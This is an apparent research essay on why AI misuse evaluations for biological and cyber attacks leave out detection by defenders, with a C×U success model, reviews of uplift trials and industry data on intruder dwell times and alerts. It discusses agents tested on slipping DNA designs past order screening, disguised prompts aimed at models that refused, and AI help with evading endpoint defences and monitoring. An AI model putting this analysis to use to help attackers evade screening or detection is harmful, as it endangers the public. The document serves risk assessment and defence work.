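Larger trials estimate uplift more precisely, but they still cover only the laboratory part of an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial by Hong and colleagues with 153 novices. AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, though it gave a modest benefit at intermediate steps.

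### Attack plans marked by experts

Trials that ask people to write attack plans can cover every stage of an attack, and they can also cover detection if the experts who grade the plans consider it.

The best-known early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), covered purchase checks, disease surveillance and police work only indirectly, if at all. Teams played non-state attackers. Of the 12 main teams, eight had a chatbot as well as the internet and four had only the internet. Three extra teams had different backgrounds. Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, and Gupta and colleagues report *p* = 0.64 for the comparison between the two conditions, far from statistical significance. RAND, the research organisation that ran the study, concluded that the models then available did not measurably change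 the risk of an attack.

An expert who expected the police to discover a plot could have rated it operationally infeasible. But as Anterola and colleagues point out, the study scored the viability of whole plans and did not estimate a probability for each stage, so the overall result cannot show whether the chatbot made plans harder or easier to detect. The models also date from the summer of 2023, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

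Meta scored detection more explicitly. The plan-writing trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) included detection avoidance among its metrics and found no significant uplift from the model. Llama 3 is much less capable than the models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about them. The trial does show that developers could already ask experts about detection in 2024.

Anthropic's uplift trials have produced more worrying results, but they provide little information about detection. Anterola and colleagues report that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and that the ratio rose to 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Gupta and colleagues list a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, apparently from a different trial, with eight to ten people in each condition. Neither account gives a separate score for detection.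 For Mythos Preview, experts reportedly found no single plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They may have considered the risk of arrest when judging success, but the summary does not specify what they took into account.

Amazon's latest trial is the clearest exception. Gupta and colleagues worked with the consultancy Nemesys Insights to collect plans from 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The 139 people in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it, a second worked only without it, and a third had it from the start. The trial could therefore measure how much the model helped people write new plans and improve existing ones.

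At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. The 32 operational experts had backgrounds such as military, intelligence or police work, or terrorism research. For each phase of the plan, they estimated the probability that security forces would step in and end the plot. A higher number means a greater chance of being stopped, according to the paper's definition and the experts' instructions, although one of the paper's tables labels the number "evasion likelihood".

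These estimates could affect the verdict. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if any one metric changed by at least 10% of its range, and the change was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. For detection, that meant the model had to reduce the estimated chance of being stopped in some phase by at least 10 percentage points. No biology metric met the standard.

The 10-point rule could miss a benefit spread over several phases. In an invented example, a plot has five phases and a 20% chance of being stopped in each, so it gets through all five 33% of the time. If a model cuts the chance of being stopped to 12% in every phase, no phase changes by as much as 10 points, but the plot now gets through 53% of the time. The experts in the trial also estimated the whole plan's chance of success, which partly addresses this problem, but they would have to notice the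 combined effect themselves.

In whole-plan estimates for the same biology plans, written with the model's help, technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while operational experts put it at 25%. For mass casualties, the estimates were 2.6% and 19.6%. The operational experts knew more about security forces but were more pessimistic about stopping the attack, perhaps because they were less aware of what could go wrong in the laboratory.

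Gupta and colleagues averaged the technical and operational experts' estimates of the likelihood of success separately, then used the lower average to judge whether a model could reliably enable an attack. In biology, the technical average was lower both times, so the operational experts' views on detection did not affect that part of the verdict.

The chemical results show why scoring detection separately can matter. The model improved some operational ratings when people revised their plans but produced no technical uplift, so a trial that scored only scientific accuracy would have missed the improvement. Gupta and colleagues found more generally that effects on science and on practical tradecraft often did not change together, so a technical score is a poor substitute for an operational one.

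Even this trial covers only some defenders. The question about being stopped refers to security forces, a term that would not normally include a supplier that turns down an order or a doctor who recognises an unusual illness. An expert might consider a refused order when rating the practical side of acquisition. Disease surveillance could affect the estimate of mass casualties, but it was not rated separately. The plans left out the attacker's escape, so the trial did not assess whether investigators would identify the culprit afterwards. Nobody carried out a plan, so every probability is an expert's opinion.

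*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the same trial in one paragraph. It reports that nearly 800 people took part and that the model stayed below the danger threshold in biology, but it doesn't mention that experts estimated the chance of being stopped. Developers' safety reports are often this brief, so one that doesn't mention detection may still rest on a trial that scored it.

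### Agents and DNA-order screening

AI agents can use software and laboratory robots as well as answer questions, so evaluators can check what they produce. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA design past the kind of screening suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the benchmark in their models' safety reports.

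The screening task is unusual because part of the score depends on a simulated defender. If the screening software flags the design, the agent fails, even if its other biological skills are strong. Evaluators can also run the task many times without asking experts to grade the results.

The agents outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks but did worst on screening. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of published methods to draw on, whereas the other two tasks rely on well-documented procedures. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused every attempt at the screening task, even though the researchers had worded the request to hide its purpose. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well those three would do at screening without their safeguards, and stronger models have come out since.

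A high score would not mean that an attacker could obtain the DNA, because the task tests only three automated checks on what a customer orders. It leaves out checks on who the customer is and why they want the product, as well as employees who might find an order odd and call the police. An agent could pass all three checks on behalf of someone whom no supplier would accept as a customer.

### Why the gap is wider than in cyber

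The screening task was feasible because that part of the defence is software. Much of a company's cyber defence is also software, so evaluators can install it on a test network and record what it flags. They have no equivalent way to test a police investigation or a sales representative who thinks a customer sounds strange.

Evaluators also can't run a biological plot from start to finish the way they can run an attack on a cyber range. Gupta and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because researchers must not let anyone carry out the plans. Evaluators usually test separate steps with harmless materials instead. But suspicion often builds over months, as a supplier, a neighbour and a colleague each notice something, and a participant who spends three days in a supervised laboratory gives such people nothing to notice.

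Involving real defenders would raise legal and ethical problems. A researcher who placed a suspicious order under a false name might break the law, and would at least deceive the supplier and risk setting off an investigation. Even the harmless Los Alamos trial needed approval from a human-subjects review board.

Defenders such as police forces and suppliers are hard to imitate because they have good reason to keep secret exactly what makes them suspicious. Attackers could use that information, but without it evaluators can't write a reliable answer key or build a realistic simulation. Evaluators can recruit people with relevant experience, as Amazon did, but those people may not be free to explain the scores they give. Anterola and colleagues list restricted access to information and small expert panels among the obstacles to estimating biological risk.

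There are also few real attacks to compare the estimates with. Anterola and colleagues note that cyber researchers can check their numbers against breach reports and other incident data, whereas the modern record of successful, sophisticated biological attacks is practically empty. If a panel estimates that police would stop 60% of plots at a certain stage, researchers have hardly any way to find out whether the true figure is 30% or 90%.

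Some results would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of which orders got past a supplier would help the next attacker, whereas a percentage on a knowledge test reveals little. Liu and colleagues list limiting such hazards as one of their principles for designing benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI has not published the method behind its agent tests for the acquisition stage. The public record probably understates how much detection has been tested, because developers and governments may not have disclosed all their tests.

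Finally, many researchers leave detection out because they think technical skill is the greater obstacle. Romero-Severson and colleagues say this about novices, and Shanghai AI Lab writes that doing the laboratory work is often the main barrier. They may be right, but a trial that supplies the materials and leaves out the police can't show whether lack of skill or detection stops more attackers.

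## Three views of what the missing stage does to risk estimates

A test without defenders shows how likely an attacker is to finish the technical steps if nobody interferes. Call this chance C, for technical success. A real attack also has to survive the people and systems trying to stop it. Call the chance of that U: the chance that no defender halts the attack before it does its harm, given that the attacker can complete the steps. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the two:

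P = C × U

Treating a score from an undefended test as the chance of a successful attack assumes that U is 1. If defenders stop any attacks, U is below 1 and the score overstates that chance. An AI model that completes an undefended attack 60% of the time would succeed 30% of the time against defenders who stop half of such attacks.

Many risk assessments depend on uplift rather than absolute success, and there the error can go either way. Write C₀ and U₀ for an attacker without AI, and C₁ and U₁ for the same attacker with it. Then:

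Uplift = (C₁ ÷ C₀) × (U₁ ÷ U₀)

An undefended test measures only C₁ ÷ C₀. In an invented example, AI raises C from 0.2 to 0.6, so evaluators report threefold uplift. Defenders stop half of the attacks made without AI, so U₀ is 0.5 and the attacker without AI succeeds 10% of the time. The true uplift then depends on how often the attacker with AI avoids being stopped.

| Case | U₁ | Success with AI | Uplift | Extra successes per 100 attempts |
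|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is noisy | 0.2 | 12% | 1.2-fold | 2 |
| AI makes no difference to detection | 0.5 | 30% | 3-fold | 20 |
| AI conceals well | 0.8 | 48% | 4.8-fold | 38 |
| AI conceals very well | 0.9 | 54% | 5.4-fold | 44 |
| Undefended test (U₀ and U₁ both 1) | 1 | 60% | 3-fold | 40 |

If AI makes no difference to detection, the test measures the uplift correctly but gives twice the true chance of success. If AI conceals well, the test understates the uplift but slightly overstates the number of extra successful attacks, which is closer than the uplift to what victims would notice. The test understates both only when U₁ is above about 0.83.

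Since U₁ can't exceed 1, concealment can multiply the measured uplift by at most 1 ÷ U₀. That limit is a factor of two if defenders normally stop half of attacks, ten if they stop nine in ten, and about 1.05 if they stop one in twenty. Help with concealment is therefore most useful to attackers who would otherwise usually be detected and stopped.

Noisy AI can also leave an attacker worse off than no AI, as it does here if U₁ falls below about 0.17. An attacker who realises this can stop using it, or use it only for planning. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) list defence evasion among four factors that influence whether attackers adopt an AI tool. They expect attackers to be more willing to adopt a tool that leaves them at least as likely to get past existing defences. A noisy tool might therefore have fewer users as well as a lower success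 rate, although novices may not know how noisy it is.

C and U must also describe the same attack. A model that tries everything quickly might have a C of 0.6 and a U of 0.2, so it would succeed 12% of the time. The same model working cautiously might have a C of 0.3 and a U of 0.8, so it would succeed 24% of the time. Multiplying the best C by the best U gives 48%, which the model doesn't reach with either approach, so evaluators can't correct an undefended score simply by multiplying it by an evasion score from a separate test.

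### Defended targets are harder

One view is that test scores overstate the danger because the tests leave out the defenders that real attackers face. The argument is strongest for long attacks, such as the 32-step attack in AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. If defenders had a 2% chance of stopping the intruder at each step, independently of the other steps, 52% of attacks (0.98³²) would get past them. With a 5% chance at each step, only 19% would.

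Multiplying Claude Mythos Preview's later completion rate of 60% by those survival rates gives a success rate of about 31% in the first case and 12% in the second. Even a defender who misses 19 out of 20 steps makes the attacker much less likely to succeed, because the attacker has to avoid detection at all 32 steps.

AISI comes closest to holding this view, with its caveat about undefended ranges. It repeated the caveat in a comparison of leading models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. But AISI is only unsure whether a model could attack well-defended systems, which is a weaker position than predicting that it would fail. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends tests with active defenders but doesn't estimate how much the defenders would lower the scores.

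Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that a model's capabilities can't establish risk without evidence of how often attackers would use them and how much harm would result. They point to phishing, where language models could already write convincing emails. Phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An industry group's phishing count dropped suddenly after a free web-domain service shut down, which suggests that writing the emails was not the main constraint. These figures predate autonomous hacking agents and are weak evidence of how common AI attacks are now, but they illustrate how a large improvement at one step may achieve little if something else stops the attacker.

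*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides more direct evidence. Adding an AI defender to existing ranges reduced attackers' success, though the amount of protection varied between runs. In one scenario, the attacker compromised no machines even though the defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the targets and looked mainly for signs of Windows attacks while the attacker used Linux tools. The result was the same against a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker's failure on a defended range is therefore weak evidence that the defender stopped it. Evaluators also need to know how often the attacker succeeds on the same range without a defender.

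The 32-step calculation also depends on assuming that steps are independent and targets are alike. Suppose half of all companies never notice an intruder, while the other half have a 10% chance of stopping one at each step. The average chance per step is still 5%, but 52% of attacks now complete all 32 steps instead of 19%, because every attack on the first group succeeds. The overstatement could be small for attackers who can choose poorly defended targets.

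Dependence between steps can also hurt the attacker, since a trace left early can expose them later. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that their model misses this because it treats each step as either a success or a failure.

Range scores can still be useful for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including the average share of steps completed on AISI's ranges, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The index mainly measures C, but its ranking of models would also hold for P if U were similar for every model. Epoch AI expected wide availability of such capabilities to cause a big increase in successful attacks unless companies patched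 vulnerabilities much faster. It did not argue that targets' defenses would prevent this increase.

### Help with hiding

A second view is that current scores miss the help AI gives with evading detection. The argument is particularly strong for skilled attackers, who have less to gain from technical assistance. Suppose AI raises such an attacker's C from 0.8 to 0.9 and U from 0.3 to 0.6. An undefended test would show an uplift of about 1.1, but the true uplift is 2.25. A developer could conclude that its model barely helps experts when it more than doubles their chance of success.

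Rodriguez and colleagues hold this view most clearly. They warn that autonomous systems could make attacks more discreet as well as more effective. Their records of attempted misuse show that attackers have sought help with endpoint defences, but not that the help worked.

The experimental evidence in their paper is weaker than the argument because it comes from a few challenges and an obsolete model. *AgentCyberRange* adds newer evidence that frontier systems can adapt attack code to defences on individual machines. Getting past the defences on one machine would help an attacker, but it doesn't show whether a team watching the whole network would have stopped the attack.

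*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, extends the argument to the records researchers use to estimate risk. It lists six sources of information about AI-enabled attacks, including capability tests, investigations of past incidents and AI providers' logs. It predicts that several will become less informative as attackers move to models they run themselves and as AI gets better at operational security.

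Better concealment could then make the threat appear to shrink while it grows. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies in one year and 60 find out. The next year they break into 200, but only 50 find out, so fewer incidents are recorded. A risk model based on recorded incidents would show an improvement even though the number of victims had doubled.

Incident records already have related gaps. Murray and colleagues note that victims can report only the attacks they have detected, and often don't report those. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Researchers therefore lack reliable counts of undetected attacks and failed attempts, both of which they would need to estimate U.

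Part of the essay's concern is about hiding the use of AI rather than the attack itself. An investigator might discover an intrusion, remove the intruder and never learn that AI was involved. This would make AI's contribution to crime harder to measure without changing U for that attack. The essay's evidence that models can evade defences comes from the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, so the two sources aren't independent. The essay calls for tests of stealth and operational security, which would help establish the size of the effect.

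### Reasons to leave detection out

One argument for the third view, that risk estimates can tolerate the omission, is that fast attackers may not need to hide. An attacker who sets off every alarm but finishes in ten minutes may have a higher U than one who works quietly for a month. Recording how long an attack takes, even on an undefended range, therefore gives evaluators some information about U if they also know how fast defenders respond.

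Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by trying more often. Murray and colleagues separate "efficacy uplift", the increase in the chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", the increase in the number of attacks. In the first example, noisy AI gave 1.2-fold efficacy uplift. If it also let attackers make ten times as many attempts, the expected number of successes would rise twelvefold. An AI that conceals well but leaves the number of attempts unchanged would raise it only 4.8-fold.

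Two groups support parts of this argument. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, rather than breakthrough capabilities, although they based this on an early 2025 model. Anterola and colleagues note that if attacks run at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend more on what AI can do than on how many attackers there are. They consider their harm estimates conservative in this respect. Neither group concludes that evaluators can leave out detection.

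The estimates by Murray and colleagues suggest a limit to how many attacks each attacker will attempt. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of the change in risk in any of their nine attack scenarios. The explanations included that more attempts might attract law enforcement and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run them. However, human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, and language models playing experts estimated the rest, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

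Another view is that C is a cautious upper limit on P. P can never exceed C, so if a thorough test shows that a model completes an attack only 2% of the time, its chance of success is at most 2% whatever defenders do. Evaluators who want to show that a model is safe can therefore ignore detection without understating the model's absolute success rate. This holds only if the test measures the model's best performance on a target at least as easy to attack as the real one.

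The limit is less useful for capable models. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, so the upper limit there is 100%, which rules nothing out. The argument also fails for uplift, because C₁ ÷ C₀ isn't an upper limit on true uplift. A developer whose danger threshold is a doubling of success could measure a 1.5-fold increase and still have a model that crosses the threshold through better concealment.

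Setting U to 1 can also distort spending decisions. If better monitoring halves U, it halves the number of successful attacks, all else equal. An estimate that assumes no detection omits this benefit, so it shows a gain from making systems harder to break into but none from hiring more responders. The same problem arises in biology when governments choose between restricting AI models and improving checks on purchases.

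Murray and colleagues estimate how likely attackers are to succeed at each tactic in MITRE's catalogue. They sometimes omit defence evasion or set its success rate to 100%, because their estimates for the other tactics already account for the chance that defences stop the attack. If only 40% of attempts to run malicious code succeed, for example, some of the failures may be due to security software, and a separate evasion step would count those failures twice.

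This is reasonable when the other probabilities are based on real attacks, which supplied most of the data for their estimates without AI. It is harder to justify for the estimates with AI, because the human and simulated experts had to infer success rates from two benchmarks of self-contained hacking tasks. The experts could allow for detection, but the benchmark scores provided little evidence about it.

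The same choice affects which tactics seem important. Murray and colleagues found that AI had the largest effects on tactics such as initial access and running malicious code, and defence evasion was not among the leading tactics. This ranking is poor evidence that AI gives little help with evasion, because a tactic left out of their model contributes zero and one fixed at 100% can't improve.

Some tests could also be too dangerous to run or publish. If such a test would not change any decision about a model's release, running it would create a hazard for little benefit. This is a reason to limit such tests, but it is not evidence that U is close to 1. An estimate that leaves out detection is equally uncertain whether the reason is safety or convenience.

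### One attempt or many

Whether attackers can make up for a lack of stealth with more attempts depends on whether they can keep trying after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. A group that would be arrested after its first failure gets only one attempt, so its chance stays at 5%.

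Many attackers fall between these extremes. If each failure has a 1% chance of stopping the attacker for good, the chance of at least one success in up to 50 attempts is 80%. If that risk is 10%, the chance of success falls to 34%. Even rare arrests can therefore change the overall chance of success more than a modest change in the success rate of a single attempt.

Much cybercrime is closer to the first extreme, because an attacker abroad can try one company after another and lose little when a company blocks the attack. Biological attacks are closer to the second. A group may have one set of premises, a few members with the right skills, and materials that took months to gather. A failure can deprive the group of all of these or expose it to the police. A low U can therefore be tolerable for a cybercriminal but ruinous for a biological attacker.

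The contrast has exceptions. A spy who spends a year getting into one ministry may not get a second chance if the ministry discovers the operation, and a biological plot might fail in private, leaving the group free to try again. The relevant difference is how much the attacker loses by failing and whether the failure exposes them.

The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If one attacker in twenty has a method that always works and the rest have methods that never work, the average success rate is still 5%, but making 50 attempts doesn't change any attacker's chance of success. Failures can also make later attempts harder, because one company may warn others. But RAND observed an AI model using progress that a different model had already made against the same system. An attack that defenders only partly clean up could make the next one easier.

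Anterola and colleagues apply a similar calculation to steps within a biological attack. They point out that an attacker may have several ways to acquire materials or deliver an agent, so estimating only one route understates the chance of success. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, at least one works 49% of the time. But this assumes that a failed attempt never gets the attacker caught. If each failure had a 30% chance of exposing and ending the plot, an attacker who tried the routes in turn would succeed 37% of the time.

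### A range score used as a probability

Anterola and colleagues show how the gap can enter an estimate of harm. They say that The Last Ones doesn't directly estimate how often real cybercrime would succeed, which is accurate because the range measures C for an attacker who is already inside the network. But elsewhere in the paper, they say it "directly measures" the probability of success.

They calculate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage from each success. For ransomware and data theft against large companies, they enter Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts as a 0.60 chance of success. They assume that AI adds 7,500 such attacks a year, each causing $4 million in damage if it succeeds, which gives $18 billion in additional harm. If defenders stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the figure would be $9 billion.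 If only 19% of those attacks survived, as in the 32-step example, it would be about $3.5 billion.

C is also uncertain because it is based on only ten attempts. With six successes, the exact 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%, or about $8 billion to $26 billion before any allowance for defenders. More attempts would narrow that range but wouldn't reveal U.

The comparison with attacks made without AI also treats defenders inconsistently. Anterola and colleagues give those attacks a 0.50 chance of success, in a set of assumptions fitted to an estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage. Since real attacks face defenders, that figure should already reflect U₀. The 0.60 for AI comes from a cyber range without defenders. Dividing the AI figure by the 0.50 gives C₁ ÷ (C₀ × U₀), the uplift from an AI that is never stopped. In the first example, this would be sixfold, higher than the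 true uplift in any row of the table.

With their figures, the success rate appears to rise only 1.2-fold, from 0.50 to 0.60. If defenders stopped more than one in six of the AI attacks, those attacks would succeed less often than ordinary ones. AI would still add harm by increasing the number of attacks.

The paper also includes a lower estimate of the same success rate, 0.084, calculated by multiplying the chances of success in successive phases of an attack. This is about one-seventh of the range result, and using it would reduce the $18 billion estimate to about $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues call the discrepancy an open modelling question and keep the higher figure in their harm totals.

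The difference between 0.60 and 0.084 doesn't measure the effect of defenders. The lower estimate includes a 60% chance of breaking into the network, a step that The Last Ones skips. Its probabilities for each phase also come from Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, a different kind of attack. That model has no separate evasion phase, although its probabilities for other phases may already reflect some detection.

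Anterola and colleagues use their judgement to account for stealth in the most sophisticated attacks. They assume that a model at Mythos Preview's level would not substantially help operations that require rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent, and they enter success rates of 1% or less. No range result supports these figures, but they show that Anterola and colleagues don't assume U is 1 everywhere.

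The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend on the range score. The paper estimates that a publicly available model would cause $67.9 billion in additional harm a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and other high-volume attacks. Even if a correction for detection removed the whole $18 billion attributed to the two attacks on large companies, the total would still be far above the $1 billion reference level. All of these figures rest on illustrative assumptions.

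Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards doesn't depend on the harm total either. A model would meet it by completing The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget fixed in advance. That is a defensible use of the range, because they would be identifying a new technical ability without claiming to measure how often real attacks would succeed.

### Where the views disagree

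The disagreement matters most if detection stops a large share of real attacks. If it stops few, scores from undefended tests overstate success only slightly, and better concealment would add little. If it stops many, the scores understate uplift when AI helps attackers evade detection and overstate it when AI makes them easier to catch. Evaluators also need to know whether they can test AI's effect on detection validly and safely. If they can't, assuming no detection may remain the best way to set an upper limit on absolute success, but the size of the uplift will still be unknown.

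## How often detection stops real cyberattacks

Nobody has measured how often defenders stop cyberattackers who could otherwise have finished their attacks, so there is no good estimate of U for real attacks. Security companies' figures on how long intruders stay in a network and how fast they spread suggest that defenders often notice them too late to prevent the damage. However, early discovery would hurt some attackers much more than others.

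### How long intruders stay and how fast they spread

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell security. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 cases of Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint defences, reports how fast intruders move. IBM, which sells security software and consulting, studies the cost of data breaches every year, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives the latest results.

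| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to discovery, all cases | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Median time to discovery, espionage | 122 days | Kutscher |
| Mean time to identify a data breach | 183 days | IBM, in SecureWorld |
| Average time for a criminal to spread beyond the point of entry | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Fastest such spread | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another | 22 seconds | Kutscher |

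Mandiant's 14 days is a median, IBM's 183 days is a mean, and the two companies studied different victims, so the figures don't contradict each other. Five breaches discovered after 1, 4, 14, 200 and 696 days would have a median of 14 and a mean of 183. A few very long intrusions can greatly raise the mean, so the median is the better guide to a typical case.

The median discovery time was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, so it has fallen by about 90% in a decade. Part of that fall may be due to extortionists striking sooner rather than to better defences, because they announce themselves when they strike. If a company learns of an intruder from a ransom note on the third day, its discovery time is short even though the attack has already disabled its computers.

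Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told them in another 34%, and most of the rest probably heard from the attacker. According to longform.social, the median intrusion lasted 9 days before discovery when victims found it themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. The average criminal in CrowdStrike's data needs 29 minutes to start spreading through a network, and 9 days is more than 400 times as long.

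The 29-minute figure leaves out intruders whom defenders removed before they could spread, so it makes attackers as a group look faster than they are. But Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that criminals spread 65% faster than in the previous year, and that in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry.

The hand-off time has changed even more, from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass their access to others who do the damage. They now often set up the second group's access during the original break-in. This leaves defenders far less time between a minor-looking alert and the arrival of the people who will lock their files, so Kutscher advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

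### An alert has to lead to action in time

The annual reports mostly give the time taken to discover an attack, but to stop one, defenders must also confirm the alert and shut the attacker out before the attack is finished.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues timed an attack from start to finish. They studied the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 active users. At 03:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder got into one of the centre's servers. The first alert came two minutes later. The monitoring system went on to raise 1,101 alerts while the intruder used the server to probe and attack other machines. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off.

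The response came 3 hours and 29 minutes after entry, which would have been too late to stop an intruder who needed ten minutes but soon enough to stop one who needed a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an equally quick response would have interrupted it if the model had also set off an alert soon after entry.

The centre had also missed an earlier chance. About a month before the break-in, the same attacker had scanned its network on five different days and triggered five alerts, but nobody followed them up.

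The centre's team is on duty around the clock, but fewer people work at night. Among the attacks with known times, more began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. Over two decades, the team detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they began. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it had compromised a system or caused damage, so same-day detection could limit the harm but came too late to prevent the break-in.

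### Why an alert is weak evidence of detection

An analyst might take hours to notice 1,101 alerts because there are so many others. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites the same study for the claims that analysts face 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and that only 0.01% of alerts relate to true attacks. The study's abstract also gives these figures together, but they cover different periods. The centre received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, before it had automatic blocking. The 0.01% comes from the 578 days after December 2020, when it received about 25,000 a day.

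In that later period, 1,114 of 14,429,534 alerts related to successful attacks, or about one in 13,000. The November 2021 intruder triggered all but 13 of them. Without that attack, the rate would have been about one in 1.1 million.

With so few real attacks, even an excellent filter produces mostly false leads. A filter that flagged 99% of the alerts from successful attacks and only 1% of the others would have flagged about 1,100 relevant alerts and 144,000 irrelevant ones over the 578 days. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged alerts would have been relevant. Without the noisy attack, the proportion would have been about one in 11,000.

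Many of the irrelevant alerts were accurate. Yang and colleagues classified 49% as benign triggers, where the system had correctly spotted something the centre had a good reason to allow, such as its own security scans. Another 27% came from attacks that the centre had blocked automatically. The remaining 24% had no clear explanation and could include successful attacks that the team missed, so the true share of relevant alerts may be higher than 0.01%.

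Automatic blocking handled 45% of all alerts and left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine people. If all nine had worked on nothing else for eight hours every day, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert.

The 0.01% figure describes alerts and is not a detection rate, since one attack can cause a thousand alerts or none. Network monitoring caught seven of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022, or 64% (95% confidence interval 31% to 89%). Account holders noticed two of the others, and other people or tools revealed the last two. The 64% comes from one unusually open research network and leaves out alerts from endpoint defences, which Yang and colleagues did not have.

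U concerns only attackers who could have completed the attack, so counting every blocked attempt could underestimate it. The centre's automatic blocking accounts for 3.9 million alerts about failed attacks, against three successful attacks in the same period, and treating each alert as an attack that defenders stopped would put U close to zero. About 97% of the alerts concerned routine scanning for ways in. Most of the people or programs responsible might not have got any further on an unguarded network, and nobody knows how many could have completed an attack.

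### When software acts by itself

Security software can avoid the delay by acting without waiting for an analyst. Prinos and Brush of Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration testing, ran the company's automated attacker against Microsoft's endpoint defences on an eight-machine network. In early trials, the defences locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no results.

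Alerts from earlier runs had built up, so the software already rated the machines as high-risk, an advantage it would seldom have against a new intruder. Prinos and Brush had to clear those alerts between runs so that the attacker could make progress. The trials show that detection can stop an attack when it prompts an immediate response, but they don't show how often this would happen on a network with no recent attacks.

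Prinos and Brush also cite a study of eleven commercial products, most of which neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the test attacks. Another study they cite found that an alert about a single step of an attack is rarely strong enough evidence for the software to act on, and that the software needs to connect several steps first.

Companies have good reason to be cautious about letting software respond to alerts automatically. If only one alert in 13,000 relates to a successful attack, software that cut off a user after every alert would mostly disrupt legitimate work. Microsoft advises customers to run each new blocking rule for 30 days in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, so they can add exceptions before the rule starts blocking.

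AI could help defenders sort real attacks from harmless activity, but so far it may be helping attackers more. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because a mistake by a defender's AI might shut down a hospital's computers, while an attacker whose AI makes a mistake can try again. The NCSC had already said in July that some attack work that once took weeks could now take minutes, leaving defenders less time to respond (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*).

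### Extortionists and spies

Extortionists need to stay hidden only until they have locked or copied the victim's files. If that takes one day, a defender who responds on the second day is usually too late.

Extortion is a large part of cybercrime. Rowe, in *Data breach investigations report*, reports that 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) involved ransomware. Verizon, which also sells security services, draws on cases from police, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. But victims often refuse to pay, and payments are shrinking, so an extortionist who gets past the defenders may still earn nothing. The victim's ability to restore its files then matters more than whether it noticed the attack. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups increasingly try to destroy the victim's means of recovery as well.

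Long-term spies have to stay hidden for the whole operation. If the victim discovers them, they lose access, and the victim may also learn which documents they have seen and change its plans accordingly.

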